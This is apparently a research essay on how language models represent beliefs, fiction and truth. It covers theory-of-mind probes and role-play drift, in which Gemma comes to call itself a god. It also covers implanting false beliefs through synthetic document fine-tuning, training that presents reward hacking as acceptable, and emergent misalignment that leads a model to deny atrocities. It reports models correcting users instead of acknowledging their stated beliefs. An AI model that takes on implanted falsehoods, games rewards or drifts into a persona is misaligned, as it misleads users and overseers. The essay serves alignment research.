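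Zhu and colleagues take this as a sign that most heads are biased toward the oracle's view, but the probe for that view had the easier task. The oracle's answers in the table depend only on which milk the statement names. Since the story always mentions almond milk last, a probe could get them right by detecting which milk came last. Noor's answers depend on the combination of which milk is named and what she saw. A linear probe can't recover that combination from two signals that are only added together, so where the probe succeeds, the model must have combined them already. The few heads that carry Noor's view are therefore the more impressive finding.

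Zhu and colleagues also treat the oracle's view as the model's own belief. But the pitcher is invented, and as with Ann's key, the model has only the narrator's account of it. A model that only tracks what a text supports would therefore give the same result.

The probes did help change the model's answers. With two options to choose from, Mistral was right about 95% of true beliefs but only 33% of false ones, which is well below chance. Adding the direction for "true for the character, false for the oracle" raised its accuracy on false beliefs to 66% but lowered its accuracy on true beliefs to 85%. Adding the direction for the character's view alone had almost no effect. The successful intervention may therefore have given the model only a signal that the two views differed, much like the one Sahin and colleagues later found.

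Prakash and colleagues later criticized this work for showing where a model represents belief information but not how the model works it out. Steele and colleagues report that Bortoletto and colleagues also found such representations to be brittle when the prompt changes.

On the mental-space view, Mistral's score of 33% reflects leakage, in which what was really in the pitcher replaced what Noor thought was in it. The view also predicts less leakage when a text states the conflict outright, as Steele and colleagues' texts about Anna's cup do. The models they tested gave the cup's real color as Anna's belief at most 3% of the time. This difference is in the predicted direction, but the comparison is loose because the models were different and the format was easier. Model strength also matters, since GPT-4 got 98% of the false beliefs right in the task where Mistral scored 33%.

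One test of GPT-4o-mini used texts that stated what color a character believed an object to be, then described someone painting it another color. The model updated the character's belief 91% of the time when she saw this happen and kept her old belief 84% of the time when she didn't. It thus usually updated her belief only when she could have learned of the change, which Fauconnier's default rule alone doesn't explain.

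### What "think" suggests

In *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026) tested 41 open models, with up to about 32 billion parameters, on 192 passages in which someone moves an object. The first character, say John, is either present or absent at the time. Each passage ends with an unfinished sentence such as "John thinks the book is in the" or "John looks for the book in the", and the researchers compared the probabilities each model assigned to the old and new locations.

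John's presence had a reliable effect on only 14 of the 41 models. The best ones chose the right location 74.5% of the time, compared with about 82.7% for people. Larger models generally did better.

Both people and models also leaned more toward a false belief after "thinks" than after "looks for". This makes sense because a speaker who was sure where the book was would more often say that John "knows" it is there. "Thinks" therefore suggests some doubt and, in terms of mental spaces, weakens inheritance from the base. The effect in people was within the range found across the models, so people could in principle learn it from patterns in language. John's presence had a much larger effect on people than on any of the models.

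### "I believe" and "I know"

In *Belief in the Machine*, Suzgun, Gur and colleagues (2024) built KaBLE, a benchmark of 13,000 questions about facts, beliefs and knowledge. Some take the form "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?" The answer is yes whether X is true or false. The 15 models they tested were right only 54.4% of the time when the user's belief was false, but about 81% of the time when the false belief was someone else's.

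A journal version of the study covered 24 models. Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025) reports that models released from May 2024 onward were 34.3% less likely to acknowledge a user's false belief than a user's true one. When the belief was someone else's, as in "Mary believes that…", their accuracy fell by only 1.6%.

The models handle Mary's beliefs better than the user's, which suggests that they have learned to correct the people they talk to. Nature Asia notes that they often corrected the user instead of acknowledging the belief. If facts leaked into belief spaces in general, the models should handle Mary's beliefs as badly as the user's.

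Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts*, found good evidence for this explanation. They tested ten open models, including four from the 2026 Qwen 3.5 family, on 1,000 statements with 18 expressions. On average, the models were 28 percentage points less accurate on false claims than on true ones after "I believe", 49 points less accurate after "I am certain", and 50 points less accurate after "I vaguely remember". But they were 14 points more accurate on false claims after "I seriously doubt". The models seem to have been judging whether the user's attitude was justified, since it is reasonable to doubt a falsehood but not to be certain of one.

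Factivity might explain part of the result for "remember". Nobody can remember that the key was in the drawer if it never was, so there is some reason to answer no when the claim is false. But "am certain" is not factive, and its gap is almost as large.

Telling the models not to check the facts raised their accuracy on false claims from 48.3% to 80.7%, averaged over "believe", "think", "suppose" and "am certain". Telling them to check the facts lowered it to 37.2%. The models can therefore often report the user's belief, but they tend to judge whether the claim is true instead. Nguyen and Salim also reduced Llama 3.1 8B's attention to the claim while it answered. Its accuracy in confirming false beliefs rose from 59% to 71%, while its accuracy in judging the same claims false fell only from 83% to 80%. The method did little for the other models.

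Suzgun and colleagues also concluded that models have a weak grasp of the fact that "know" is factive. This is hard to test with claims about the real world. Suppose a user says, "I know that Sydney is the capital of Australia." A model that handles "know" correctly could accept the claim because the user presupposes it, or deny that the user knows it. The sentences about what Ann knows or thinks about the key would make a better test, because the model has no prior information about the key. They would also test leakage in the other direction, from a belief into the base, which none of these experiments measured well. None of the experiments tested the prediction that presupposed content leaks upward more often than the main claim of an embedded clause.

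### Frontier models in 2026

Nguyen and Salim didn't test closed models, so it is unclear how the strongest systems of 2026 would do on KaBLE. More evidence is available on stories and conversations. Older models could be very fragile. In a 2025 study by Sclar and others, cited by Sahin and colleagues, GPT-4o scored 9% and Llama-3.1-70B scored 0% on false-belief stories chosen to be difficult. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) describes models that reason in writing and take a character's perspective without being prompted. These models also sometimes remark that a story is a classic false-belief test, so part of their success on familiar stories may come from recognizing the format.

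FANToM is a benchmark of conversations that people join and leave, so some participants miss what others say. A LessWrong post, *frontier models still lag behind humans at robust belief*, reports a rerun on 174 of FANToM's 870 sets of questions. The strictest score counts a set only if the model correctly answers every question about the participants' beliefs and knowledge. GPT-4 scored 12.3 in 2023. GPT-5.5 scored 67.4, and Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro all scored above 60. People scored 87.5. These scores are approximate because another model graded the responses and some questions have debatable answers.

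In one error, Opus 4.8 treated a man who had joined a conversation late as if he had heard an earlier story about volunteering in Ecuador. We would expect this error from a model that attributes its own information to every participant. But that tendency can't explain the opposite error, which GPT-5.5 made in another conversation when it required explicit confirmation that a participant had taken in something said in their presence.

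## Whether a model's sense of what is true survives stories, role-play and long conversations

If a narrator says Paris is in Italy, a model may keep its stored answer, France, alongside the narrator's, or the narrator's answer may replace it until the story ends. Researchers can test this by checking whether a truth probe gives different readings for the same statement when the preceding text changes.

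On the mental-space view, novels and games should not change the base space. On the fourth view, any reading can change once the text supports another. The possible-worlds view allows either outcome. None of the experiments swaps one name for another, so the results are not evidence for or against the first view.

A model can have a stable sense of what is true even if measurements of it change in response to evidence. A person who learns from a reliable article that a country has moved its capital should change their mind. The harder test is whether the measurements also change when the text gives no evidence about the world.

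### What a premise does to a probe

Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, measured how one sentence changes a probe's reading of the next. They tested two sizes of Llama 2, and OLMo-7B with and without further training to follow instructions. One of their texts opens with a school science question about when New York has its shortest days. It then labels two premises as correct, that New York is in the northern hemisphere and that December falls in its winter. It ends by labelling the answer "June" as either correct or incorrect, and the probe reads the model's activations at that point.

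Adding premises moved the probes' outputs in the right direction. One probe on Llama-2-7B, trained on texts without premises, gave answers an average probability of 0.50 when no premises came before them. With premises, the average rose to 0.78 for answers that followed from them and fell to 0.24 for answers that contradicted them.

But the same probe also responded to text that should have made no difference. When the researchers replaced the premises with random characters, the probe's reading typically moved 1.04 times as far as it had with the real premises. Unrelated sentences moved it 0.90 times as far. Training the probe on texts that included premises reduced these figures to 0.52 and 0.58, so part of the error came from the probe rather than the model.

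Suppose the text says it is incorrect that December falls in New York's winter. A model could take the text at its word, in which case the premise no longer supports the answer "December". Or it could rely on its own view of New York, in which case the label "incorrect" should change nothing. Schouten and colleagues scored departures from each policy. Let p be the probe's reading of an answer with no premise, p⁺ its reading after a premise labeled correct, and p⁻ its reading after the same premise labeled incorrect:

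- Error if the model takes the text at its word: E3 = max((p⁻ − p)/(p⁺ − p), 0)
- Error if the model relies on its own view: E4 = |p⁻ − p⁺| / |p⁺ − p|

If the premise has any effect, the two errors can't both be zero. On the science questions, the first error was 0.21 and the second was 1.36 for the probe described above, so Llama 2 came much closer to treating the text as true. Instruction tuning pushed OLMo's later layers further in that direction.

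In a second set of texts, which described pictures, the pattern often reversed. With one probe, a supporting description raised the average reading from 0.51 to 0.90 when the text called the description correct, and to 0.81 when the text called it incorrect. The word "incorrect" probably had little effect. The researchers' scoring makes this look like the model relying on its own view, but the model never saw the pictures and so had no view of them. The science questions are therefore better evidence.

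Schouten and colleagues also found no layer where a probe was accurate but unaffected by premises. In another experiment, they shifted a premise's activations in Llama-2-13B toward "false" without changing the wording. The probe's readings for answers that followed from the premise dropped by up to about ten percentage points, so the model's assessment of the premise affects its assessment of the conclusion.

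These results fit the fourth view, but they are also compatible with a base space, because Fauconnier's base accepts plain assertions by default and the premises were plain assertions. The results are evidence against a record of facts that the text can't change.

### When a passage contradicts what the model has learned

If a model keeps a stored answer, a passage that contradicts it should affect the model differently from one that agrees. Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026), in *How Context Shapes Truth*, compared the two in four models with 3 to 12 billion parameters. They told each model to support or refute a statement, with or without a relevant passage. At the last token before the response, they subtracted the activation for the false response from the activation for the true one. This gave one vector with the passage, v_c, and one without it, v_n, and they measured the angle between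 them:

θ = arccos( v_c · v_n / (‖v_c‖ ‖v_n‖) )

The vectors were almost perpendicular in the early layers and closest in the middle ones, though the angle between them never reached zero. In later layers, the angle either leveled off or grew again. Passages that contradicted the model's stored knowledge turned the vector further than passages that agreed with it. In the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the angle was 13 to 22 degrees larger with a contradicting passage than with irrelevant text. With an agreeing passage, it ranged from 10 degrees smaller to 2 degrees larger than with irrelevant text.

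This suggests that the model still has its stored answer while it reads the passage, since otherwise the passage would have nothing to conflict with. Passage length is a confound, though, because the contradicting passages averaged 82 words, against 51 for the others.

The angle θ also can't show whether a falsehood has moved to the true side. Swapping the labels "true" and "false" would reverse both vectors and leave the angle between them unchanged. So θ measures how a passage changes the difference between supporting a statement and refuting it, whichever is right. Finding an inversion requires a probe with a fixed true side.

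### Opposite day and the chakra conversation

Andrew Lampinen and colleagues at Google DeepMind used such a probe in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*. They asked Gemma 3 27B yes-or-no questions, supplied "Yes" or "No" as the assistant's reply, and read the activation at that word. If φ(q, a) is the probe's score for answer a to question q, their measure is

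margin = Σ [φ(q, true answer) − φ(q, false answer)]

A positive margin means that true answers lie further toward the true side. A negative margin means that the readings have inverted.

The first probe was trained on questions with no earlier conversation. When the user announced an opposite day and the assistant gave a couple of reversed answers, the margin for unrelated science questions turned negative. This is weak evidence about what the model takes to be true, because the probe may have learned to detect right replies instead of true ones. On opposite day, the right reply to "Is the Earth larger than the sun?" is "Yes."

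They therefore trained a second probe on questions from both ordinary and opposite-day conversations, with labels that always followed the facts. Then they replayed two role-play conversations. In one, the assistant discusses its own consciousness. In the other, it describes the spiritual power of chakras and ends up calling itself a god. The second probe's readings for general science stayed roughly the same, but its readings for questions about the topic of each conversation inverted. Gemma's accuracy followed the same pattern:

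| Questions | No earlier conversation | Opposite day | Consciousness conversation | Chakra conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General science | 99.0% | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | not tested |
| Chakras | 77.8% | not tested | not tested | 0% |

The readings could also change back quickly. In a script where two copies of a model argue about whether they are conscious, the readings flipped each time Gemma switched parts. Adding one exchange to the chakra conversation, in which the assistant criticizes its earlier replies, moved the readings a good part of the way back. Gemma hadn't written the original conversations, but an actual conversation with Gemma about consciousness had a similar effect. The 12-billion-parameter version also showed the inversion, while readings from the 4-billion-parameter version hardly changed.

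Lampinen and colleagues attribute the changes to role-play, and the speed of the reversals supports that explanation. A model that had come to believe in chakras should need more than one exchange to start abandoning the belief. This is the strongest evidence in this area for the fourth view, because the readings followed whatever the current speaker vouched for. But the readings for general science stayed stable, which suggests that the model changes only the points on which a character differs from everyone else.

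These results call for caution because "Do you experience qualia?" has no agreed answer, yet the researchers counted "no" as factual. The chakra questions are clearer, but the study covers only a few conversations. The probe also reads the activation after the answer is already in place, so it can't show that what it measures causes the answer.

Milder versions of the effect seen with role-play scripts occur in ordinary use. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) describes earlier research in which LLaMA-2-70B drifted from its assigned personality within eight rounds of conversation. It also describes other work which found that such drift is strongest when the conversation turns to the model's own nature or the user is vulnerable.

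### Fiction that announces itself

Explicit fiction affected Gemma much less than the role-play did. In two further conversations, the user asks for a story and the assistant writes one. A story about a civilization living inside the sun barely moved the readings, and a story about a conscious language model named Gemma moved them somewhat more.

The mental-space view explains this well. A request for a story is a space builder, so the story's content stays in the story's space. Nothing in the chakra conversation marks the assistant's claims as pretense, so they go into the base space like any other assertion. A defender of the fourth view could reply that the author of a story doesn't vouch for what happens in it, so the assistant has made no claims in the story that its later answers must match.

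Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, found that models' judgments of truth are also more stable when the fiction is familiar. They gave 21 models a list of 100 statements and then asked them to judge a further true statement as true, false or neither. Some lists came from well-known fiction, with claims such as "Bikini Bottom, the home of SpongeBob SquarePants, is in the Pacific Ocean." Others used invented names, as in "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates." The lists with invented names generally made models withdraw more of the true statements they had accepted before, often more than half.

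A model that recognizes SpongeBob can keep his city apart from real ones, while nothing identifies Norminsk as fiction. Dies and colleagues counted the answer "neither" as a withdrawal, but after 100 sentences about places that don't exist, it is reasonable to suspect that the next one doesn't either. On this reading, the models' answers reflected how reliable the list was, as Ravfogel and colleagues' co-occurrence account predicts.

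Another difficulty is that the "true" side of a probe may not mean "actually true". In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B with five kinds of truth, including truths within fiction, such as that Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor. Probes trained on any one kind worked well on the others. So a probe trained only on facts about the real world puts Frodo's journey on the same side as the boiling point of water. On the possible-worlds view, this is expected if the model evaluates each sentence at the world it is about and the probe detects only the resulting truth value. Distinguishing Frodo's journey from a real one would require some further signal.

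Ying and colleagues also told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person making statements about the world. The probes trained on ordinary truths then scored only about 0.55, where 0.5 is chance. Another probe, trained on every kind of text together, separated the statements well. But the researchers had labeled the true statements as lies because the user had asked for falsehoods, so this probe classifies requested falsehoods as honest.

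Lampinen and colleagues' second probe did the reverse, because its labels matched the facts even on opposite day. The two studies used different models, so the comparison is loose. Still, it suggests that activations can encode both what is literally true and what the context calls for, and that which of the two a probe finds depends on its labels.

### Whether a model believes its role

A model playing Charles Darwin should say that light travels through a substance called the luminiferous aether, because physicists thought so when he died in 1882. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, tested whether the model's truth readings change too. They used 15 personas from the past, including Darwin, Marie Curie and an unnamed Athenian chronicler. For each, they wrote 120 false statements that the person would have believed and 120 on similar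 topics that the person would have rejected.

Most of their results concern Llama 3.3 70B. They placed each statement in the user's turn and read the activation at its last token. To compare models, they rescaled each probe's score s using its average scores for ordinary false and true statements:

calibrated score = (s − average for false) / (average for true − average for false)

A falsehood that moved all the way from a typical false score to a typical true one would therefore gain 1.

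They compared several ways of giving the model a persona. The weakest was a prompt describing the person. Fine-tuning on 300 answers in character was stronger, and the strongest was character training, which teaches the model a written description of the person's outlook and then trains it on the character's reflections about itself. For contrast, they also trained a model on bad medical advice, a known way to produce emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow kind of bad behavior makes a model behave badly on unrelated subjects.

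They also tested how firmly each model maintained its claims. They wrote a false claim into the model's side of the conversation, then either objected ("Are you sure? Many experts disagree") or asked a question whose answer depended on the claim.

| Training | False statements tested with the probe | Shift toward "true" | Stood by the claim | Reasoned from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on answers in character | What the person believed | +0.05 | 14% | 35% |
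| Character training | What the person believed | +0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Bad medical advice | Denial or praise of historical atrocities | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

Fine-tuning made the model convincing as Darwin but barely changed its truth readings. The model took on the assigned identity in 98% of tests. When challenged, it usually retracted false claims, often while still in character, but it maintained true claims from the same period 65% of the time.

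It is harder to tell how large an effect a prompt alone has. For Llama, Sturgeon and colleagues report the effect only in the probe's raw units. A persona prompt lowered the scores of all kinds of statements, but lowered those of the persona's own beliefs least. For the smaller Qwen 3 8B, they report that a prompt raised the calibrated scores of the persona's beliefs by 0.03 relative to the other falsehoods, and that the difference was positive for only 9 of the 15 personas.

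The figure for character training is also uncertain, because the paper gives 0.124 as the shift but elsewhere gives the same number as the gap between the two kinds of falsehood at layer 30. At layer 56, where the researchers took the other two readings in the table, the gap is 0.201. With either figure, the readings moved more than under fine-tuning. They also moved in both directions, since the model became less confident in modern truths that the person's era rejected.

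The atrocity result is the most surprising because medical advice has nothing to do with these events. This kind of training therefore differs from training that implants a particular claim. Statements about ordinary facts moved by only 0.01, so the probe wasn't just scoring everything higher. The training rotated the model's truth direction, so the researchers fitted a new probe, but the original probe showed an even larger shift for atrocity denial (0.48 instead of 0.29). The behavioral figures, which cover 13 categories of statement, are weaker evidence. The model also defended falsehoods about harmless subjects at high rates, so it may just have become less likely to back down from any claim.

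For fine-tuned personas, the results favor the mental-space view. When the model speaks as Darwin, it endorses the aether, but the reading of what is true changes little. A probe could also distinguish, with 95% accuracy, what a persona would have believed from what it would have rejected. The probe's direction was almost exactly perpendicular to the truth direction (cosine −0.003). So the model has information about what Darwin would accept that is distinct from its information about what is true, as one would expect if his beliefs have their own space. A difference in style between old theories and made-up falsehoods could also help such a probe.

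Emergent misalignment fits the fourth view more easily. If the truth readings belong to the Assistant character, they should change when training changes that character. A defender of the base space can plausibly reply that training, unlike a story, can change the base space, but this doesn't explain why training on medical advice would change the truth readings for statements about history.

### Why the readings invert for Gemma and hold for Llama

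Lampinen and colleagues found that a few turns of role-play can invert a model's readings. Sturgeon and colleagues found that hundreds of training examples in character hardly move them. The number of parameters doesn't explain the difference, because inversion was stronger in the larger Gemma models, and Llama is larger than any of them. The methods differ in several ways:

| | Lampinen and colleagues | Sturgeon and colleagues |
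|---|---|---|
| Activation read | "Yes" or "No" in the assistant's reply | Last token of a statement in the user's turn |
| What came before | A conversation in which the assistant had already taken a side | A persona prompt, or training in character |
| Claims that could move | The ones at issue in the conversation | Beliefs common in the person's time, which nobody had mentioned |
| Measure | Whether true answers score above false ones | Distance moved between typical false and typical true |

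There is less reason for the assistant's role to affect the reading of a sentence in the user's turn, because that sentence doesn't commit the assistant to an answer, as a "Yes" in its own reply does. This can't be the whole explanation, since Sturgeon and colleagues report that their results changed little when they scored the statements in the assistant's turn instead.

The word being probed may matter more than whose turn it appears in. "Yes" has no content of its own, so the activation there has to reflect whether "yes" is the right reply to this question in this conversation. The last token of a full statement can reflect whether the statement is true without a reply. The two can differ even without role-play. *Represented but misread* (2026) describes two base models that almost always answered "False" to negated statements, although a probe just before the answer could still separate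 the true statements from the false ones perfectly. An inverted reading at Gemma's answer therefore doesn't show that the true answer had disappeared from earlier activations.

The two studies' results differ even less once their choice of questions is taken into account. Nothing in Llama's context argued for the aether, so the model had to infer Darwin's opinion from his period, whereas Gemma had just processed a long exchange in which the assistant insisted on the power of chakras. Gemma's readings also held steady on subjects that the conversation hadn't touched, so the two studies largely agree about such claims.

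Calibration affects what each study can detect. A margin shows clearly when true and false answers change places, but its size has no natural unit. Calibration gives the shift a natural unit, but the shift is averaged over 120 statements, so a few beliefs could cross to the true side without raising the average much. There is some sign of such variation, since the fine-tuned personas defended about 27% of claims whose probe scores were one standard deviation above average, compared with 7% of those one standard deviation below.

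The probes could also be faulty. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* found that probes from layers 4 to 10 of Llama-3.1-8B, trained on sentences without "not", classified true sentences containing "not" as false, and false ones as true. This happened without any role-play, and the problem disappeared in the middle layers. Gemma's inversion is unlikely to be this kind of error, because it continued through the later layers. In Sturgeon and colleagues' study, the original probe did no better than chance on chat-formatted text at layers 24 to 30 of Llama but worked well at layer 56, so the results from layer 56 deserve more weight.

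The most likely way to reconcile these findings is that role-play changes which answer a model treats as right for its character, but has much less effect on how it represents a plain statement. That would support the idea of a base space, though one that ordinary assertions and further training can still change. The fourth view would be stronger if the model's representations of plain statements also inverted.

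Neither group ran the experiment that would decide between these. After the chakra conversation, one could put a plain statement about chakras in the user's turn and apply a calibrated probe to its last token. One could also have Llama, as Darwin, defend the aether for several turns, then ask whether it exists and probe the activation at "Yes". If the plain statement stays on the false side while "Yes" moves to the true side, the model is keeping its own answer separate from its character's. If both move, the conversation has changed the only signal these probes can detect, and a defender of the base space would have to look for the stored answer elsewhere.

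## Whether models come to believe claims that their training texts mark as false or fictional

Unlike a conversation, training changes a model's weights, so a mistake in training can affect every later conversation. If a training document introduces a claim with "The following story is false," the model should learn both what the claim says and that it is false. In several experiments, models learned the claim but largely failed to learn that it was false.

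### Why training is harder than reading

Suppose a model reads "It is false that Ed Sheeran won the Olympic 100 meters" in its prompt. If someone then asks who won, the words "it is false that" are still in the context, and the model can attend to them. If the model was instead trained on the sentence, those words are not in the context, and it can take them into account only if training stored them together with the claim.

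The training objective does little to bring this about. Let d be a disclaimer and c₁, …, cₙ the tokens of the text below it. Training minimizes the loss

L = −log P(d) − Σ log P(cₜ | d, c₁ … cₜ₋₁)

Each term in the sum rewards the model for predicting a word of the false text. No term measures what the model would answer about the claim without the disclaimer. A training step of size η on this document also changes the loss on any later answer, by roughly

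−η (g_document · g_answer)

Each g is a gradient, the direction in weight space that raises the loss fastest. If the gradients for the document and for the answer "Ed Sheeran" point in similar directions, training on the document makes that answer more likely, regardless of what the disclaimer means. A model could learn to expect the claim only after a disclaimer, but the training objective doesn't require this.

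Models also sometimes fail to disregard unreliable text in their prompts. In *The SMeL Test* (2025), models summarized two sources and were told to ignore the unreliable one. In one comparison, the unreliable source still influenced 43% of Llama 3.3 70B's summaries and 24% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's.

### How deeply models believe implanted claims

Fine-tuning can implant a false claim in a model quite firmly when the training texts carry no disclaimer. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested this with 24 false claims. Their main method was synthetic document fine-tuning, in which one language model writes thousands of articles, textbook passages and other documents that treat a claim as true, and another model trains on them. For each claim, the researchers trained Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 such documents of about 500 tokens each, mixed with an equal number of ordinary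 web pages.

One claim was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F, when the normal temperature is 350°F. A model might repeat this when asked but never use it, so the researchers looked for signs of a deeper belief:

- **Reasoning from the claim.** The model writes code for a smart oven, for example, or estimates a bakery's budget for maintaining its ovens. A second model judges which temperature the answer fits.
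- **Defending it under challenge.** The researchers tell the model that its training included something false and that it should reason from first principles. They also ask it to find errors in a text containing the claim, and have another model argue against it for four turns.
- **Representing it as true.** A truth probe trained on 200 general-knowledge questions reads the activations for the claim.

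The fine-tuned models passed most of these tests. They often tried to persuade the opposing model, and the probe classified most implanted claims as true and the facts they replaced as false. Longer reasoning made little difference. Qwen3-32B changed its position partway through in no more than 10% of cases.

A persuasive system prompt also affected the model's reasoning and inverted the probe's readings for most claims, but the model often abandoned the claim under pressure. An inverted reading alone does not show a deep belief. Editing individual facts directly in the weights did poorly throughout.

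Belief in plausible claims, such as the claim that Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025, held up best. Belief in claims that contradicted basic knowledge broke down easily. A model trained to believe that gravity weakens with the cube of distance used this law in physics problems, but called it false when asked to critique a text that stated it. The probability a model assigned to a claim before training predicted fairly well how well the training worked, with r² near 0.6 on most measures.

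In a stricter test, researchers looked for any direction that separated implanted falsehoods from true statements. They implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in Llama 3.1 8B and tested each probe on a subject left out of its training. The probes identified most of the falsehoods, but missed all those about events after the model's training data ended and three of the five about earlier events. One probe relied partly on a feature for hypothetical scenarios, so the model may represent implanted claims somewhat like suppositions. The probe also relied on a feature for how normal a text seemed, and it may have detected the style of the synthetic documents, which used an unusual number of words expressing surprise.

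A LessWrong post, *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief in your LLM?*, argues that current tests can't distinguish believing a claim from role-playing the belief. Slocum and colleagues told a model to pretend to believe a false claim. It did well on direct questions but much worse when they also told it to scrutinize its answers. This rules out simple pretense, though perhaps not a role that a model maintains when challenged.

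In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) found that a model expressed an implanted belief but did not behave as if it held it. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) as compatible with good behavior. The model then expressed this view even when challenged. They then trained it to cheat on coding problems. If it regarded cheating as acceptable, learning to cheat should not have made it misbehave elsewhere. But its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across training runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 without the documents. Stating the same view in the prompt during training did prevent the wider misbehavior.

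Documents that linked cheating to a new trait (judging actions by their consequences) did shape what the model learned from cheating. Jose and Stastny conclude that implanting can add an association more easily than override one. Slocum and colleagues' implanted facts may not be equally shallow, because a view about what is acceptable may behave differently from a claim about cakes. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* also found a limited effect on attitudes, as synthetic documents about subjects such as factory farming changed the sentiment of directly related answers but not behavior on downstream tasks.

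### Documents labeled as false

Slocum and colleagues also put disclaimers on their documents. One identified the document as synthetic text meant to make models believe something false. Another also listed the false parts. After training, both disclaimers weakened the model's belief in the least plausible claims but had little or no effect on its belief in the rest. Yet when the researchers showed the model these documents and asked whether they were trustworthy, it easily recognized that they were false.

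In *Epistemic Goggles*, Penman (2026) found much the same in Qwen3-8B. One set of documents described Ed Sheeran winning the men's 100 meters at the 2024 Olympics, and another described an invented dentist in Portland. In the labeled versions, passages before and after each document stated that its contents were entirely untrue. Penman also ran short tests on 24 invented novelists and 50 other invented entities. The table shows how often the model's answers treated the content as false.

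| Training | Sheeran | Dentist | Novelists | Other entities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documents without labels | 22% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| Documents labeled as untrue | 22% | 0% | 1% | 12% |
| Documents without labels, gradients edited | 94% | 76% | 89% | 94% |

Labels never raised the share by more than five percentage points. Penman's scoring may overstate belief in the invented people, because it counted an answer that gave the dentist's opening hours as belief, and people can say that Sherlock Holmes lives in Baker Street without believing that he exists. The Sheeran claim is the better test because it conflicts with a real result.

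The last row comes from a module that edits the gradients during fine-tuning. Penman trained the module on other documents so that a model fine-tuned through it would answer as if its prompt had identified the documents as fiction. A second version attributed the documents to a safety test by Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. The resulting model cited this source in 79% of the answers that rejected the claims about the dentist and in none of its answers to neutral questions. Even a fairly small model can therefore store a claim together with its source, as a mental space requires, although ordinary training on labeled documents did not produce this.

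Another approach makes a claim's status part of what the model must predict. *Just as Humans Need Vaccines, So Do Models* (2025) proposes pairing false claims with corrections and training the model to produce the corrections.

It is unclear whether models learn that a claim is fictional more readily than they learn that it is false. In *gabeorosan's shortform*, the LessWrong user gabeorosan describes an informal test on a single claim. Naming a fiction author reduced belief in the claim more than a flat denial did, but gabeorosan later attributed the result largely to differences in phrasing.

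An instruction to pretend did prevent belief when it was used in chats. Slocum and colleagues trained a model on chats with a system prompt that listed the false facts and told the model to pretend they were true. Without the prompt, the trained model no longer accepted them. The researchers suggest that training had changed the part of the model that handles role-play. Sturgeon and colleagues, who reused some of these belief tests, found that fine-tuning a model in character barely changes its truth readings, which would fit this explanation. A simpler explanation is that a model told to pretend may already give the required answers, so training has little to change. In documents, the instruction to pretend weakened belief but did not fully prevent it.

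### Tags that a model learns to trust

A label might work better if the model has learned what it implies about other texts. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, tested this with Pythia-2.8B. They replaced the names of famous people with random aliases, so that "xyz" might stand for Cleopatra. Short definitions linked aliases to people, and each definition began with one of two tags, which were also random strings. Training had two stages:

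1. The model saw definitions along with questions and answers about the aliases. Definitions with the reliable tag always fit the answers, and those with the unreliable tag never did.
2. The model saw only definitions of new aliases, with the same two tags.

The model then answered questions about the new aliases better when their definitions had carried the reliable tag, by a small but statistically significant margin. The model had learned to predict the words of both kinds of definition equally well, so the tag affected how much the model used a definition rather than how well it memorized the wording.

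After the first stage, the gradients of definitions with the reliable tag were more closely aligned with those of the matching questions and answers, which may explain how this happens. By the formula above, a training step on such a definition improves the answers more. The researchers could not establish what causes the alignment.

The model may not retain the tag as a record of a claim's source. When the tag came first in the definition, as in the main experiment, a linear probe on the activations for a question could not recover which tag the alias's definition had carried. The tag seems to have changed how strongly the model learned a claim without causing the model to store it separately.

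In a further experiment, they skipped the first stage and used "is" and "is not" as the tags. The model linked an alias to a person more strongly after "is" than after "is not", but showed no such difference on questions about the person's attributes, such as their country. This is mixed evidence that the model learned the negation.

Slocum and colleagues, by contrast, found that it made no difference whether their documents cited famous institutions, invented ones or none. All the documents supported the same claim, so nothing in the fine-tuning encouraged the model to treat these sources differently.

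### Fiction that models already know

Ordinary training includes a great deal of fiction. Roland and So (2026), in *Generative AI & Fictionality*, cite an analysis that found that a third of about 170,000 books used to train Meta's LLaMA were fiction. Yet chatbots can identify Frodo as a fictional character, probably because they also train on reviews and encyclopedia articles that describe novels as works of fiction. Penman's documents about Sheeran had labels, but there were no independent texts about how the story was invented.

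Dies and colleagues' comparison of familiar fiction with invented claims fits this explanation. After a list of fictional claims, the median model stopped accepting 27% of the true statements about cities that it had accepted before. After a list of invented claims, the figure was 51% or 53%, depending on how the researchers had made up the names. For definitions of words, the figures were 34% after fictional claims and 49% or 67% after invented ones.

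The study also relabeled either the fictional or the invented statements as true, retrained a truth probe, and measured the share of true statements that the probe no longer accepted. That share stayed below 8% in every subject area, and the difference between fictional and invented claims was less consistent. Neither test changed the model itself, since relabeling affected only the probe and the lists affected only what the model read. The study therefore shows that familiar fiction disturbs a model's judgments less than invented claims do, but it doesn't show that familiarity prevents false beliefs from forming in training.

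### Leakage, or no separate space at all

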